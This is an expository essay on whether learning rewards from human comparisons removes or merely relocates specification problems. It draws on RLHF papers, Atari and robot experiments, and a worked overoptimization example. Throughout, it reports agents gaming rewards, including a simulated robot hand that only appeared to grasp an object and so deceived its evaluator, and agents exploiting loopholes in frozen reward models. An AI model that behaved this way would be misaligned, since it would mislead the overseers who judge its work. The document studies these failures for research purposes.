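# Whether Learning the Reward Function Removes Specification Problems or Only Relocates Them

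## Written rewards, learned rewards and where each can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that grades what it did. Training changes the agent's policy to make highly graded behaviour more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action. The best policy collects the most reward, on average or with later reward discounted. For a chatbot, the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the language model is the policy, since it gives every possible answer some probability.

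Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward as given. Board games have a winner and a loser, but tasks like answering email or cleaning a room come with no score, so somebody has to supply one. The obvious way is to write it as a rule or program, such as a game score or a set of unit tests for code. A written reward is misspecified if it gives a high score to something its designers do not want. When an agent earns high reward this way without achieving what they wanted, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking.

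The other way is to learn the reward. People compare examples of behaviour, a neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its output serves as the reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) calls it a central framework for aligning large language models with human preferences. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents the method as a step towards removing the need for people to write goal functions, because a goal that is even slightly wrong can produce dangerous behaviour. Researchers still disagree about whether the method removes specification errors or only moves them elsewhere.

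### Two written rewards that failed

The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly award points for progress around the course. The researchers had included it in an internal benchmark of racing games because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where the boat could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent's average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

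The flipped Lego brick is more instructive, because the designers had a correct reward but could not train with it alone. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. A reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else expresses that exactly. With only this reward, the arm learned nothing on the full task, since random movement almost never produces a grasp followed by a stack, and so there was no success to reinforce. They therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps (reward shaping), giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it. One version calculated the lifting reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm earned it by turning the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and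 colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. Other versions produced a grip unsuitable for stacking, or an arm that never let go of its brick, because doing so would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Popov and colleagues eventually got the plain 1-or-0 reward to work by starting practice runs at points along an already successful attempt. That requires a demonstrator or controller that can do the task. Without one, a designer often has to choose between a correct reward that is too sparse to learn from and a slightly wrong one that is easy to learn from.

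In both cases the learning algorithm worked as intended. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, and add that a better algorithm can make matters worse because it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. A reward that was good enough for a weaker optimizer may therefore not be good enough for a stronger one.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled reward learning up to deep neural networks. Software cuts two clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The researchers drop the pairs that can't be compared and store the rest. With a language model, the person reads two answers to the same prompt instead of watching clips.

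The next job is to turn choices into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to estimate scores from pairwise contests. It gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depend on the two scores alone:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

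For a video clip, $r$ is the sum of the rewards over its steps. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves each prediction the same.

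To fit the reward model, the software adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_a \ln P(a \succ b) + \mu_b \ln P(b \succ a)\big]$$

Here $\mu_a$ is 1 if the person chose $a$, 0 if the person chose $b$, and one half for a tie. If the person chose $a$, the loss is 0.31 for a model that gave this choice a probability of 0.73, and 1.31 for a model that gave it 0.27.

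The 2017 method allows for human error by assuming that one response in ten is random, so the predicted probability never goes above 0.95, however far apart the scores are. Random errors favor neither good nor bad clips and average out with more data, but mistakes that many people share do not. If 60 percent of people prefer the worse of two answers because it makes a better impression, the plain Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the worse answer scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and more labels would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

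Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to score well on the reward model. In the 2017 experiments, all these steps ran in parallel, with new behaviour sent out for comparison while training continued. Language-model developers usually work in stages instead, first fine-tuning the model on answers that people wrote, then training a reward model on comparisons, then optimizing the policy against it.

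In that final stage they do not simply push for the highest score. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy may then drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model, so developers charge it for the distance it travels. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

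$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we divide the trained policy's probability of giving an answer by the starting policy's probability of giving it, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average over the answers the trained policy gives. The result, measured in nats, is zero if nothing has changed and grows without limit as the policy comes to favour answers that used to be rare. A policy that always gives an answer the starting policy gave one time in fifty has a KL divergence of $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats. Training then maximizes the mean reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. The developers choose $\lambda$, and a small value means heavy optimization pressure.

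### Labelling error and reward-model error

Between what people want and what the policy ends up pursuing there are now two places where a written reward had one. The recorded judgments may differ from what people want, which is labelling error. And the reward model may differ from the recorded judgments, above all on behaviour unlike anything in its training data, which is reward-model error. (A policy can also fail to learn what its reward asks for, but that happens with written rewards too.)

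A real comparison that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on chatbots, shows how reward-model errors and label errors can arise. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer. The pairwise label used to train a reward model records only that preference, not whether the person chose the answer for its accuracy, length or caution. Reward models that had learned to favor correct, long or hedged answers would all predict this label equally well. Their predictions would differ only on some later answer that is long, hedged and wrong, and scoring that answer highly would be a reward-model error. If the person had misremembered and picked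 Zuma, the label itself would have been wrong, and a reward model that fit it perfectly would have learned the mistake.

*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* divides the problems more finely into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. Misgeneralization is clearly reward-model error. Ambiguity is harder to classify because, when two people want different things, no single score is right for both. Leike and colleagues set that question aside in 2018 and considered the case of one agent and one user. Most experiments simplify in a similar way, by treating one score as the truth.

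### Three kinds of answer

A made-up example helps show what optimization does to such errors. Suppose a language model gives good, middling and poor answers to some prompt, with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Good and middling answers each make up 49 percent of the output, and poor ones make up 2 percent. The reward model scores good answers 0.54, middling ones 0.36 and poor ones 0.64. It correctly ranks good answers above middling ones, but it ranks the rare poor answers above both.

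The numbers are adapted from an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), an economist's analysis of when to build preferences into training. Gans writes the reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature. Here the weights are 0.6 for quality and 0.4 for the spurious feature, which only the poor answer has.

The objective above has an exact solution. Add the condition that the shares sum to one, set the derivative with respect to each share to zero, and the best policy turns out to be the starting policy with each share multiplied by $\exp(\text{proxy}/\lambda)$ and the whole rescaled to sum to one. "Proxy" is the proxy reward, the score that training pushes up. True quality plays the part of what experimenters call the gold reward, the score that stands for the truth. The rest is arithmetic:

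| | Good | Middling | Poor | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.454 | 0.743 | 0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.130 | 0.087 | 0.525 | 0.818 | 0.32 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.752 | 0.021 | 0.227 | 0.559 | 0.780 | 0.81 |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.142 | 0.000 | 0.858 | 0.626 | 0.471 | 3.05 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table. The gold reward, which represents true quality, rises with it at first, peaks a little under 0.82 near λ = 0.09, and then falls well below its starting value. Overoptimization is the stretch where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Researchers have since measured similar curves with real reward models.

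Optimizing against the reward model helps before it hurts because light pressure mostly removes middling answers, which the reward model correctly scores 0.18 below good ones. Poor answers score only 0.10 above good ones and start out rare. The ratio of poor to good answers grows by a factor of $\exp(0.10/\lambda)$, which is 2.7 at λ = 0.1 but 148 at λ = 0.02. By then the middling answers are gone, so more pressure only increases the share of poor answers.

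This reward model would have looked fine before the policy was trained. It correctly ranks 92 percent of pairs of unlike answers drawn from the starting policy, and its correlation with true quality is 0.82. It misranks the other 8 percent, which are the pairs that contain a poor answer. After optimization at λ = 0.02, practically every pair of unlike answers contains a good one and a poor one, and the reward model misranks practically all of them. A test on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence of a reward model's accuracy on the answers a strongly optimized policy will produce.

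The size of the error matters less than where it falls in the ranking. If the poor answer had scored 0.50 on the proxy, its score would still have been far too high (it would be 0.24 without the spurious feature), but strong pressure would have brought mean quality to 0.9 because the good answer would have stayed on top. The example assumes a fault at the top of the ranking and shows what follows from it. How common such faults are has to be measured in real reward models.

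The calculation also doesn't depend on where the proxy came from. A hand-written program that returned 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 would have produced the same table. So if learning has an advantage, it must be that it produces fewer faults at the top or makes them easier to find and fix.

### Removed, moved, or moved somewhere better

The most hopeful position is that learning the reward function largely solves the specification problem. Leike and colleagues made this case in 2018, relying on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn what users intend accurately enough. In support, they note that most humans manage to understand what others want, and that neural networks have already learned fuzzy concepts nobody can write down as a formula, such as what distinguishes cats from dogs. The second is that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour.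 They compare this to a problem in computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can be very hard but checking a proposed trip is quick. Krakovna and colleagues add that judging whether an outcome has been achieved is often easier than specifying it, with a backflip as the stock example. Leike and colleagues conclude that "the design specification problems should disappear" if the right data are there and the reward model generalizes correctly.

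The paper supports this with a short existence proof. If any courses of behaviour avoid every specification problem, some reward function rewards exactly those that do, and a policy that is optimal for that function will stay among them. The proof is correct but establishes little, because it applies equally to written rewards. A perfect reward program for the CoastRunners race also exists in this sense. The approach depends on whether a reward model can find such a function from a practical number of labels. The paper lists loopholes in the reward model among the main obstacles, says that whether these obstacles can be overcome in practice is possibly the approach's greatest weakness, and states that success is not guaranteed. The analogy with checking a round trip is also limited, because human judges, unlike that check, make mistakes.

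If a policy is optimized hard against a reward model and its true quality, measured independently of that model, still rises or at worst levels off, that would be evidence that learning the reward function removes specification problems. The evidence would be stronger if the remaining errors shrank quickly with more labels.

Krakovna and colleagues' account suggests that learning the reward function relocates specification problems more than it removes them. A learned reward can lead to specification gaming whenever it differs from the designer's true preferences, either because the human feedback is wrong (labelling error) or because the reward model generalizes poorly (reward-model error). In one case of wrong feedback, a simulated robot hand fooled its human evaluator by only appearing to grasp an object. OpenAI's 2016 post on CoastRunners had raised a related worry. It suggested human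 feedback as a remedy but warned that a neural network that extrapolates rewards to new settings could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. Gans describes a general mechanism in which harder optimization lets a spurious feature increasingly dominate the choice of outputs.

If the relocation view is right, the pattern in the table should recur, with the proxy reward rising while performance on the true objective falls. The specific fault would vary by task, but nearly every task would have one. More data or a larger reward model would delay the decline without preventing it. The most telling finding would be that evaluators approve more wrong answers after training than before, since labels from those evaluators could not reveal the problem.

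One can accept all of this and still prefer the learned reward, because the error has moved to a place where people can find and correct it. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) stresses that a human who is repeatedly asked for judgments can spot undesired behaviour and correct it. Krakovna and colleagues agree that additional feedback can correct attempts to exploit the reward model. The 2018 paper adds that separating the goal from the behaviour lets people test the reward model against fresh judgments without running the policy. It also argues that if judging is easier than doing, the reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than the policy.

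Jan Leike and Shane Legg co-wrote the 2017 post, the 2018 paper and the 2020 article, so the three hardly represent opposing views. They differ mostly in how much they emphasize the best case, the faults, or ways to fix those faults.

In the three-answer example, the repair view holds only if the people comparing answers mark the poor one down. Suppose the poor answer scored 0.64 because it hardly appeared in the training comparisons, so its score was a guess. A fresh round of comparisons, drawn from the policy at λ = 0.02, would consist largely of poor answers. People would mark them down against the good ones, and the score would drop. If it dropped to 0.24, where it would have been without the spurious feature, the same pressure would yield a mean true quality of 0.9 at a KL divergence of only 0.71, and what looked like a disaster would have exposed an error that was easy to fix. But suppose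 people had seen plenty of these answers and liked them. Further rounds of comparisons from the same people would then confirm the 0.64. Someone outside the loop, with better information or more time than the people who gave the labels, would have to notice the error.

Evidence in favour of repair would need to show that fresh labels restore true quality at a cost developers can bear, and that the fault does not return in another form at the next round of training. Repair should also cost less than patching a written reward, which people can debug too. Popov and colleagues, for example, found the flipped brick by watching the arm. In the 2017 post, Leike, Martic and Legg report that their agents gamed the reward model if the human feedback stopped too soon. This suggests that continued correction is valuable, but it also means that someone has to keep paying for it.

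## Simulated robots and Atari games trained on human comparisons

The first evidence comes from two experiments by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano and colleagues published the first in 2017, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) built on it. Both are old, and the reward model for the 2017 robots, with two layers of 64 units, is tiny by present standards. But most of the tasks came with a written reward, so the researchers could hide it from the agent, train on comparisons alone, and then use it to measure how well the agent had done. This hidden score serves as the gold reward.

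### Learning a task from 700 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used seven Atari games and eight tasks in a physics simulator, such as getting a one-legged "Hopper" or a many-legged "Ant" to move to the right. Contractors read a short description of each task and then judged pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair and between 30 minutes and five hours in total on each task. In other runs, a program replaced the contractors and picked the clip with the higher hidden score. These synthetic labels contain no lapses of attention or differences of opinion, so they help separate reward-model error from human error.

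The reward was the average of an ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels. The software sent people the pairs of clips on which the three models disagreed most, in order to collect labels where the reward was least certain. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

With 700 human labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels they did slightly better than with the true reward, which is surprising because those labels carry information only about the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded any behaviour that usually comes before a high score. Popov and colleagues wanted the same effect when they added intermediate rewards to the Lego task by hand, but their agent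 learned to flip the brick.

Something similar happened in the driving game Enduro, where points come from overtaking and an agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes. The contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the actual score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on comparisons never matched those trained on the score, even with synthetic labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so some of the differences between games may be due to luck. Matthew Rahtz independently reproduced the method, getting it to work on Pong with synthetic labels and on staying level with other cars in Enduro with human labels.

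That last task was one of three for which the benchmarks had no written reward. In the best known, the Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that took one person less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear how to write a reward for these behaviours by hand, which is a little too strong for the backflip. A footnote to OpenAI's post on the experiment gives a one-line formula that took the researchers two hours to write. It multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depends mostly on its height, and it also produces backflips, though much less elegant ones. The comparisons saved about an hour and gave a better result, but a written reward was possible.

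The labels were also cheap. People reviewed less than 1 percent of what the agents did, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage came to about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

### A specification in the labelling instructions

Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors instructions for comparing clips, and the published instructions read a lot like written rewards. For the Ant, the first priority was for the robot to stand upright. If neither robot was upright, the one with the higher center was better, and if both or neither were upright, speed to the right broke the tie. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to bring its tip to a target, contractors were told that being near for a while and then far for a while is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. This amounts to a penalty that grows faster than the distance, a choice about the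 shape of the reward function that a researcher made in advance.

On the Ant task, the human labels clearly beat the synthetic ones, apparently because the labelers were asked to prefer an upright robot. The benchmark's written reward already had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The instruction specified the task better than the bonus did. That improvement came from whoever wrote the instruction rather than from the learning algorithm, and a bad instruction would also have affected the policy through the labels.

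Still, an instruction to a person is easier to write than a program. A contractor who reads "standing upright" needs no formula for the angle of the body, and will probably not count an Ant balanced on its head. People fill in what the instruction leaves out, but they may not do so as the researchers intended, which became a problem in the 2018 experiment.

Some instructions were meant to make contractors' judgments fit the reward model, which predicts a choice from the sum of the rewards within each clip. Contractors were to judge only events they could see in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. People don't naturally judge this way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites work from 2022 which found that human choices are better predicted by regret, meaning how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best the agent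 could have done, than by summed reward. A driver who passes two cars but could easily have passed five has a high reward and a high regret. If a contractor marks that clip down, the judgment will push the reward model towards undervaluing passing cars.

### What the labellers could not see

The written rewards for the robot tasks also penalized large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque. That was sensible for a benchmark, since the comparison would otherwise have been unfair, but it means the near-match with the true reward holds for a version of the task limited to what is visible on video. On a real robot, high torque wastes energy and wears out joints, so an engineer would want the penalty back and would have to write it by hand.

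The torque problem was easy to foresee, but the researchers discovered another blind spot only when an agent exploited it. A person compared clips of a robot hand from a single camera, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI reported this in its post on the experiment and showed the fix, thick white lines drawn into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

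Krakovna and colleagues attribute the case to wrong feedback, and more labels of the same kind would not have helped. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general version of this. They let $s$ stand for what really happened, $O(s)$ for what the evaluator saw of it, $G$ for its true value, and $B$ for the evaluator's belief about what lies behind the picture. If the same events always produce the same picture, then a reward model with unlimited comparisons learns, up to a constant,

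$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

This is the value the evaluator expects, given the picture. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and everything else 0, and an evaluator who sees the hand overlapping the object thinks a grasp is 80 percent likely. A real grasp and a hand hovering in front of the object then both score 0.8, while a visible miss scores 0. Training strongly rewards the policy for getting from a miss to an overlap, but not for getting from hovering to grasping, which is much harder. The white lines made the two pictures different, so a grasp could score 1 and a hovering hand 0.

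Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew exactly what policy had produced the clips, and who reasoned perfectly, would still give correct feedback despite the ambiguous picture. In practice, someone has to notice the trick. The OpenAI researchers did, presumably by looking at the scene from another angle, and then changed what the evaluator could see.

### Pong with early labels only

In one comparison, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model about 5,000 synthetic labels at the start of training and none afterwards. An ordinary run spread 5,500 labels over the whole of training. On Pong, giving all the labels at the start sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them. It hit the ball back and forth in volleys that repeated the same sequence endlessly. The labels were synthetic, so human vision had nothing to do with this failure.

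Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changes during training, so labels collected at the start capture only part of the true reward. In Pong, a beginner loses nearly every point, so early clips show many misses and hardly any winning shots. A reward model can fit these clips well by learning only that missing the ball is bad, in which case an endless volley maximises the learned reward.

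In DeepMind's post on the same experiment, Leike and colleagues stress that the agent keeps exploring after feedback stops, so the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that nobody has judged, and it may overestimate them. This explanation is compatible with the first, in which the reward model misses something valuable. In both, the labels were accurate and the error came from when the software collected them, since nearly the same number of labels worked when they were spread over the run.

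### A finished reward model and a new agent

Ibarz and colleagues examined this kind of failure more closely. They trained agents on nine Atari games and gave them recordings of a human expert's play to start from, because an agent can't learn from comparisons alone about places it never reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress. Agents trained on both did better than pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and became better than humans at Pong and Enduro. A full run used 6,800 mostly synthetic labels over 50 million steps.

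A low game score after such a run can have four causes, which Ibarz and colleagues try to tell apart. The reward model may not fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximize the learned reward, the annotator may click on the wrong clip, or the annotator may want something other than the game score. Synthetic labels exclude the third cause and largely exclude the fourth, so runs that use them mostly test the first two. The researchers tested the first by plotting the learned reward against the true one. The two agreed reasonably well in most games, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. The researchers estimated the effect of wrong clicks by deliberately corrupting synthetic labels. Their human annotators made mistakes on 5 to 10 percent of pairs, and corruption at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

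The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not help significantly in any of the nine games, although a finished reward model should make the task easier because the agent no longer has to learn from a reward that is wrong at first and keeps changing. The new agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed. The agents overoptimized the learned reward even though the labels were accurate and the reward model had just been used to train a good policy.

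Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to the timing of the learned reward. It matched the true reward less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. A label covers a whole clip of 25 steps and doesn't show which step deserved the credit. If picking up a key earns points, for example, the reward model might assign some of the credit to the frames just before the agent touches it. In ordinary play the total reward is still correct, because the agent passes through those frames once and then takes the key. But an agent that repeatedly steps up to the key and backs away can collect the early credit without limit.

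*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the frozen-reward test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with synthetic labels. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first agent trained while the labels came in, from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training improved the first agent, but a second agent trained from scratch on the frozen reward did worse. When the first agent trained for longer, almost all the labelled clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about the progression from bad running to good, which a new agent has to go through from the start.

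This problem weakens the case for learned rewards, and the good results of 2017 could not have revealed it. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward can't train a new agent, the method has not really learned a reward function but has trained one policy, using the reward as a temporary guide. That may be fine for someone who only needs that policy, but nobody could then train a better agent on the same reward.

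Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models trained on 52,326 distinct comparisons predicted held-out comparisons about as well as their training comparisons. But policies optimized against these models did very badly on the true reward, and the models consistently scored those policies above ones trained on the true reward.

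### Why fresh labels closed the loopholes

In the ordinary 2018 runs, an agent that found the key trick would not have kept it for long. After every 100,000 steps, the software picked clips at random from the agent's latest behaviour and sent them for labelling. If an agent spends half its time stepping back and forth, about half the clips will show it doing so. These clips lose to any clip that shows scoring, and once the reward model has trained on the new labels, the trick no longer brings a high reward. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, where developers collect inputs that make a network fail and train the network on them.

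The process depends on the exploit being common. Clips covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.7 percent, and the labelling rate fell during the run to about an eleventh of its initial level. A trick that an agent used once in a thousand clips would probably go unlabelled. It would also barely lower the average score, the measure both papers report.

New labels from human annotators arrived only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, and until then the agent could go on exploiting any loophole it had found. Even with quicker labels, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the true score drop while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, though the loopholes that opened during online training later closed.

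### Reward pits

Human labels generally worked less well than the program's synthetic labels. They did better only in Beamrider and were clearly inferior in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Wrong clicks explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute the rest to the annotators' attempts to help.

The labels show that annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The same kind of help had worked well in Enduro a year earlier, but here it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent gets stuck repeating something useless. If heading for a ladder earns reward, an agent may earn more by repeatedly heading for the ladder than by climbing it.

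The theory of written rewards has a precise account of this. Krakovna and colleagues mention that intermediate rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Such a reward gives every situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pays only for the difference, which without discounting is

$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If an agent is rewarded for the change in value between places, moving from a place worth 2 to a place worth 5 earns 3, and moving back loses 3. Any loop adds up to zero, so the agent can't accumulate reward by going in circles, as the boat did in CoastRunners. A person who prefers the clip that moves in a promising direction is also giving intermediate rewards, but nothing ensures that these add up to zero over a loop. The labels would have to penalize every retreat by as much as they reward the advance, and no annotator could keep track of that across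 thousands of clips that each last under two seconds.

In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators also marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent learned to be passive. The game doesn't deduct points for dying, and an expert may accept some deaths to reach a treasure. In Pong and Breakout, annotators prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agents sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

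These agents received fresh human labels throughout training, but the labels didn't correct them because comparisons convey the relative size of rewards badly. In Pong, a clip that shows the dropped ball should lose its comparison, but a clip that shows the easy hit afterwards wins. If the reward for the hit outweighs the penalty for the drop, the agent gains by dropping the ball. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. Annotators who waver over close calls reveal something about size by how often they disagree. When an annotator is consistent, the reward model has to infer size from chains of intermediate cases that may never come up.

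### Hacking while the labels keep coming

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that they "only found persistent reward hacking when the preference feedback was frozen", and that online feedback is effective at preventing it in Atari games. Their evidence supports this well for loopholes in the reward model. With accurate labels, the three games that collapsed under a frozen reward model did not collapse under one updated online, and the 2017 Pong result is consistent with this.

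That claim is too strong to cover everything Ibarz and colleagues observed, and their own appendices contain counterexamples. An agent that drops the ball to get an easy restart earns high reward in a way nobody wanted, as does one that sits still in Montezuma's Revenge. They classify these as misalignment between the annotator's reward and the game's, as if the annotators had wanted a different game. That fits the annotators' dislike of deaths, but it is hard to believe that anyone wanted a passive character or a dropped ball. Both behaviours are specification gaming by the definition used here, and they persisted while annotators were still providing labels. Each condition with human labels was run only once, so the results can't show how often such behaviour would recur.

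Seaquest is another exception, which occurred with synthetic labels. The player steers a submarine that must surface for air. The agent failed to learn this in every version of the 2018 experiment, and Ibarz and colleagues traced the failure to a penalty they had set too low. They had removed the end-of-game signal, which would have given away part of the task, and had the labelling program count this penalty instead. An agent that stayed down had more time to shoot enemies, which more than made up for the penalty. The agents ended with about 500 points, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward, though that algorithm had the advantage of seeing the reward at every step. The error in the written reward passed through the labels into the reward model, and fresh labels repeated it. In 2017, by contrast, the instructions had told human contractors not to let the submarine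 run out of air, and OpenAI reported that agents trained on human feedback learned to value oxygen.

Atari games are a favourable place to try online feedback because everything that matters is on the screen, and a person can usually recognize it within two seconds. Crashing a car in a game harms no one, and if an agent exploits a loophole for a million steps before anyone labels it, only computer time is wasted. Developers of language models later adopted repeated rounds of labelling too, but an evaluator may read a language model's wrong answer carefully and still approve it.

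*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tests learned rewards on a task that is harder to label, in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer. At each step, the software tries 256 variations on a plan, scores them with a frozen reward model, and acts on an average weighted towards the best. The plan comes from a policy that copies demonstrations and, on its own, opens the drawer every time. With a reward model trained on 300 comparisons made by one of the researchers, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 attempts. The arm pulled at the air about 10 centimeters short of the handle.

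The researcher's labels were excellent by the usual measure. When he made a choice, it agreed with the true ranking 97.6 percent of the time, and the reward model predicted 97 percent of held-out choices. The trouble seems to have come from 55 pairs of clips he couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by the true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they ranked only the pairs he had decided, it never opened the drawer. The missing information was in the close calls, which an honest annotator marks "can't tell". In a separate test with synthetic labels, they used half of 500 labels on the planner's own attempts, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done. Success rose from 11 of 20 runs to 8 of 10, and the average true reward rose from 504 to 834. Relabelling therefore helped on a robot too, although the program that did the labelling had no trouble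 with close calls.

A policy can succeed more often while also exploiting a flaw in its learned reward. *CriticHack* (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy against Robometer, a learned reward model that judges camera images, and the policy opened the right drawer 10.2 percentage points more often. It also acted on the wrong object more often, and the effect appeared again on a physical robot. The reward model scored successes above failures, but it scored failures involving the wrong object above other failures, so training turned some of the other failures into wrong-object ones. An Atari score would have counted such mistakes automatically, but on the robot someone had to think to check which object it had touched. To repair this without labels, the researchers edited the images to put objects that the instruction hadn't mentioned back in place, then scored each attempt again.

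## Summaries trained on human judgments and on a written metric

In the Atari experiments, researchers treated the game score as the true objective, so they could only measure how closely a learned reward matched it. Summarization allows a fairer comparison between learned and written rewards, because nobody treats the written metric as the true measure of quality and people can judge the summaries directly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used a learned reward and a written metric separately to choose summaries for the same task, then asked people to judge the results.

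### Reddit posts and 80 contractors

Reddit users who write a long post often add a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The OpenAI researchers had a language model summarize such posts from a public dataset, keeping each summary under 48 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 35 words. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. The policy began as a model fine-tuned to imitate the posters' summaries. Those summaries also served as the reference, so a preference rate of 60 percent means that people chose the model's summary over the poster's in 60 percent of comparisons.

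OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains why the researchers took care over the labels. In an earlier project, labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, and the quality of the trained models reflected this. Those models mostly copied whole sentences from the text. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. The researchers explained what they meant by quality, answered questions in a chat room, held video calls with individual labellers and kept checking how often the labellers agreed with them. The contractors made about 65,000 comparisons.

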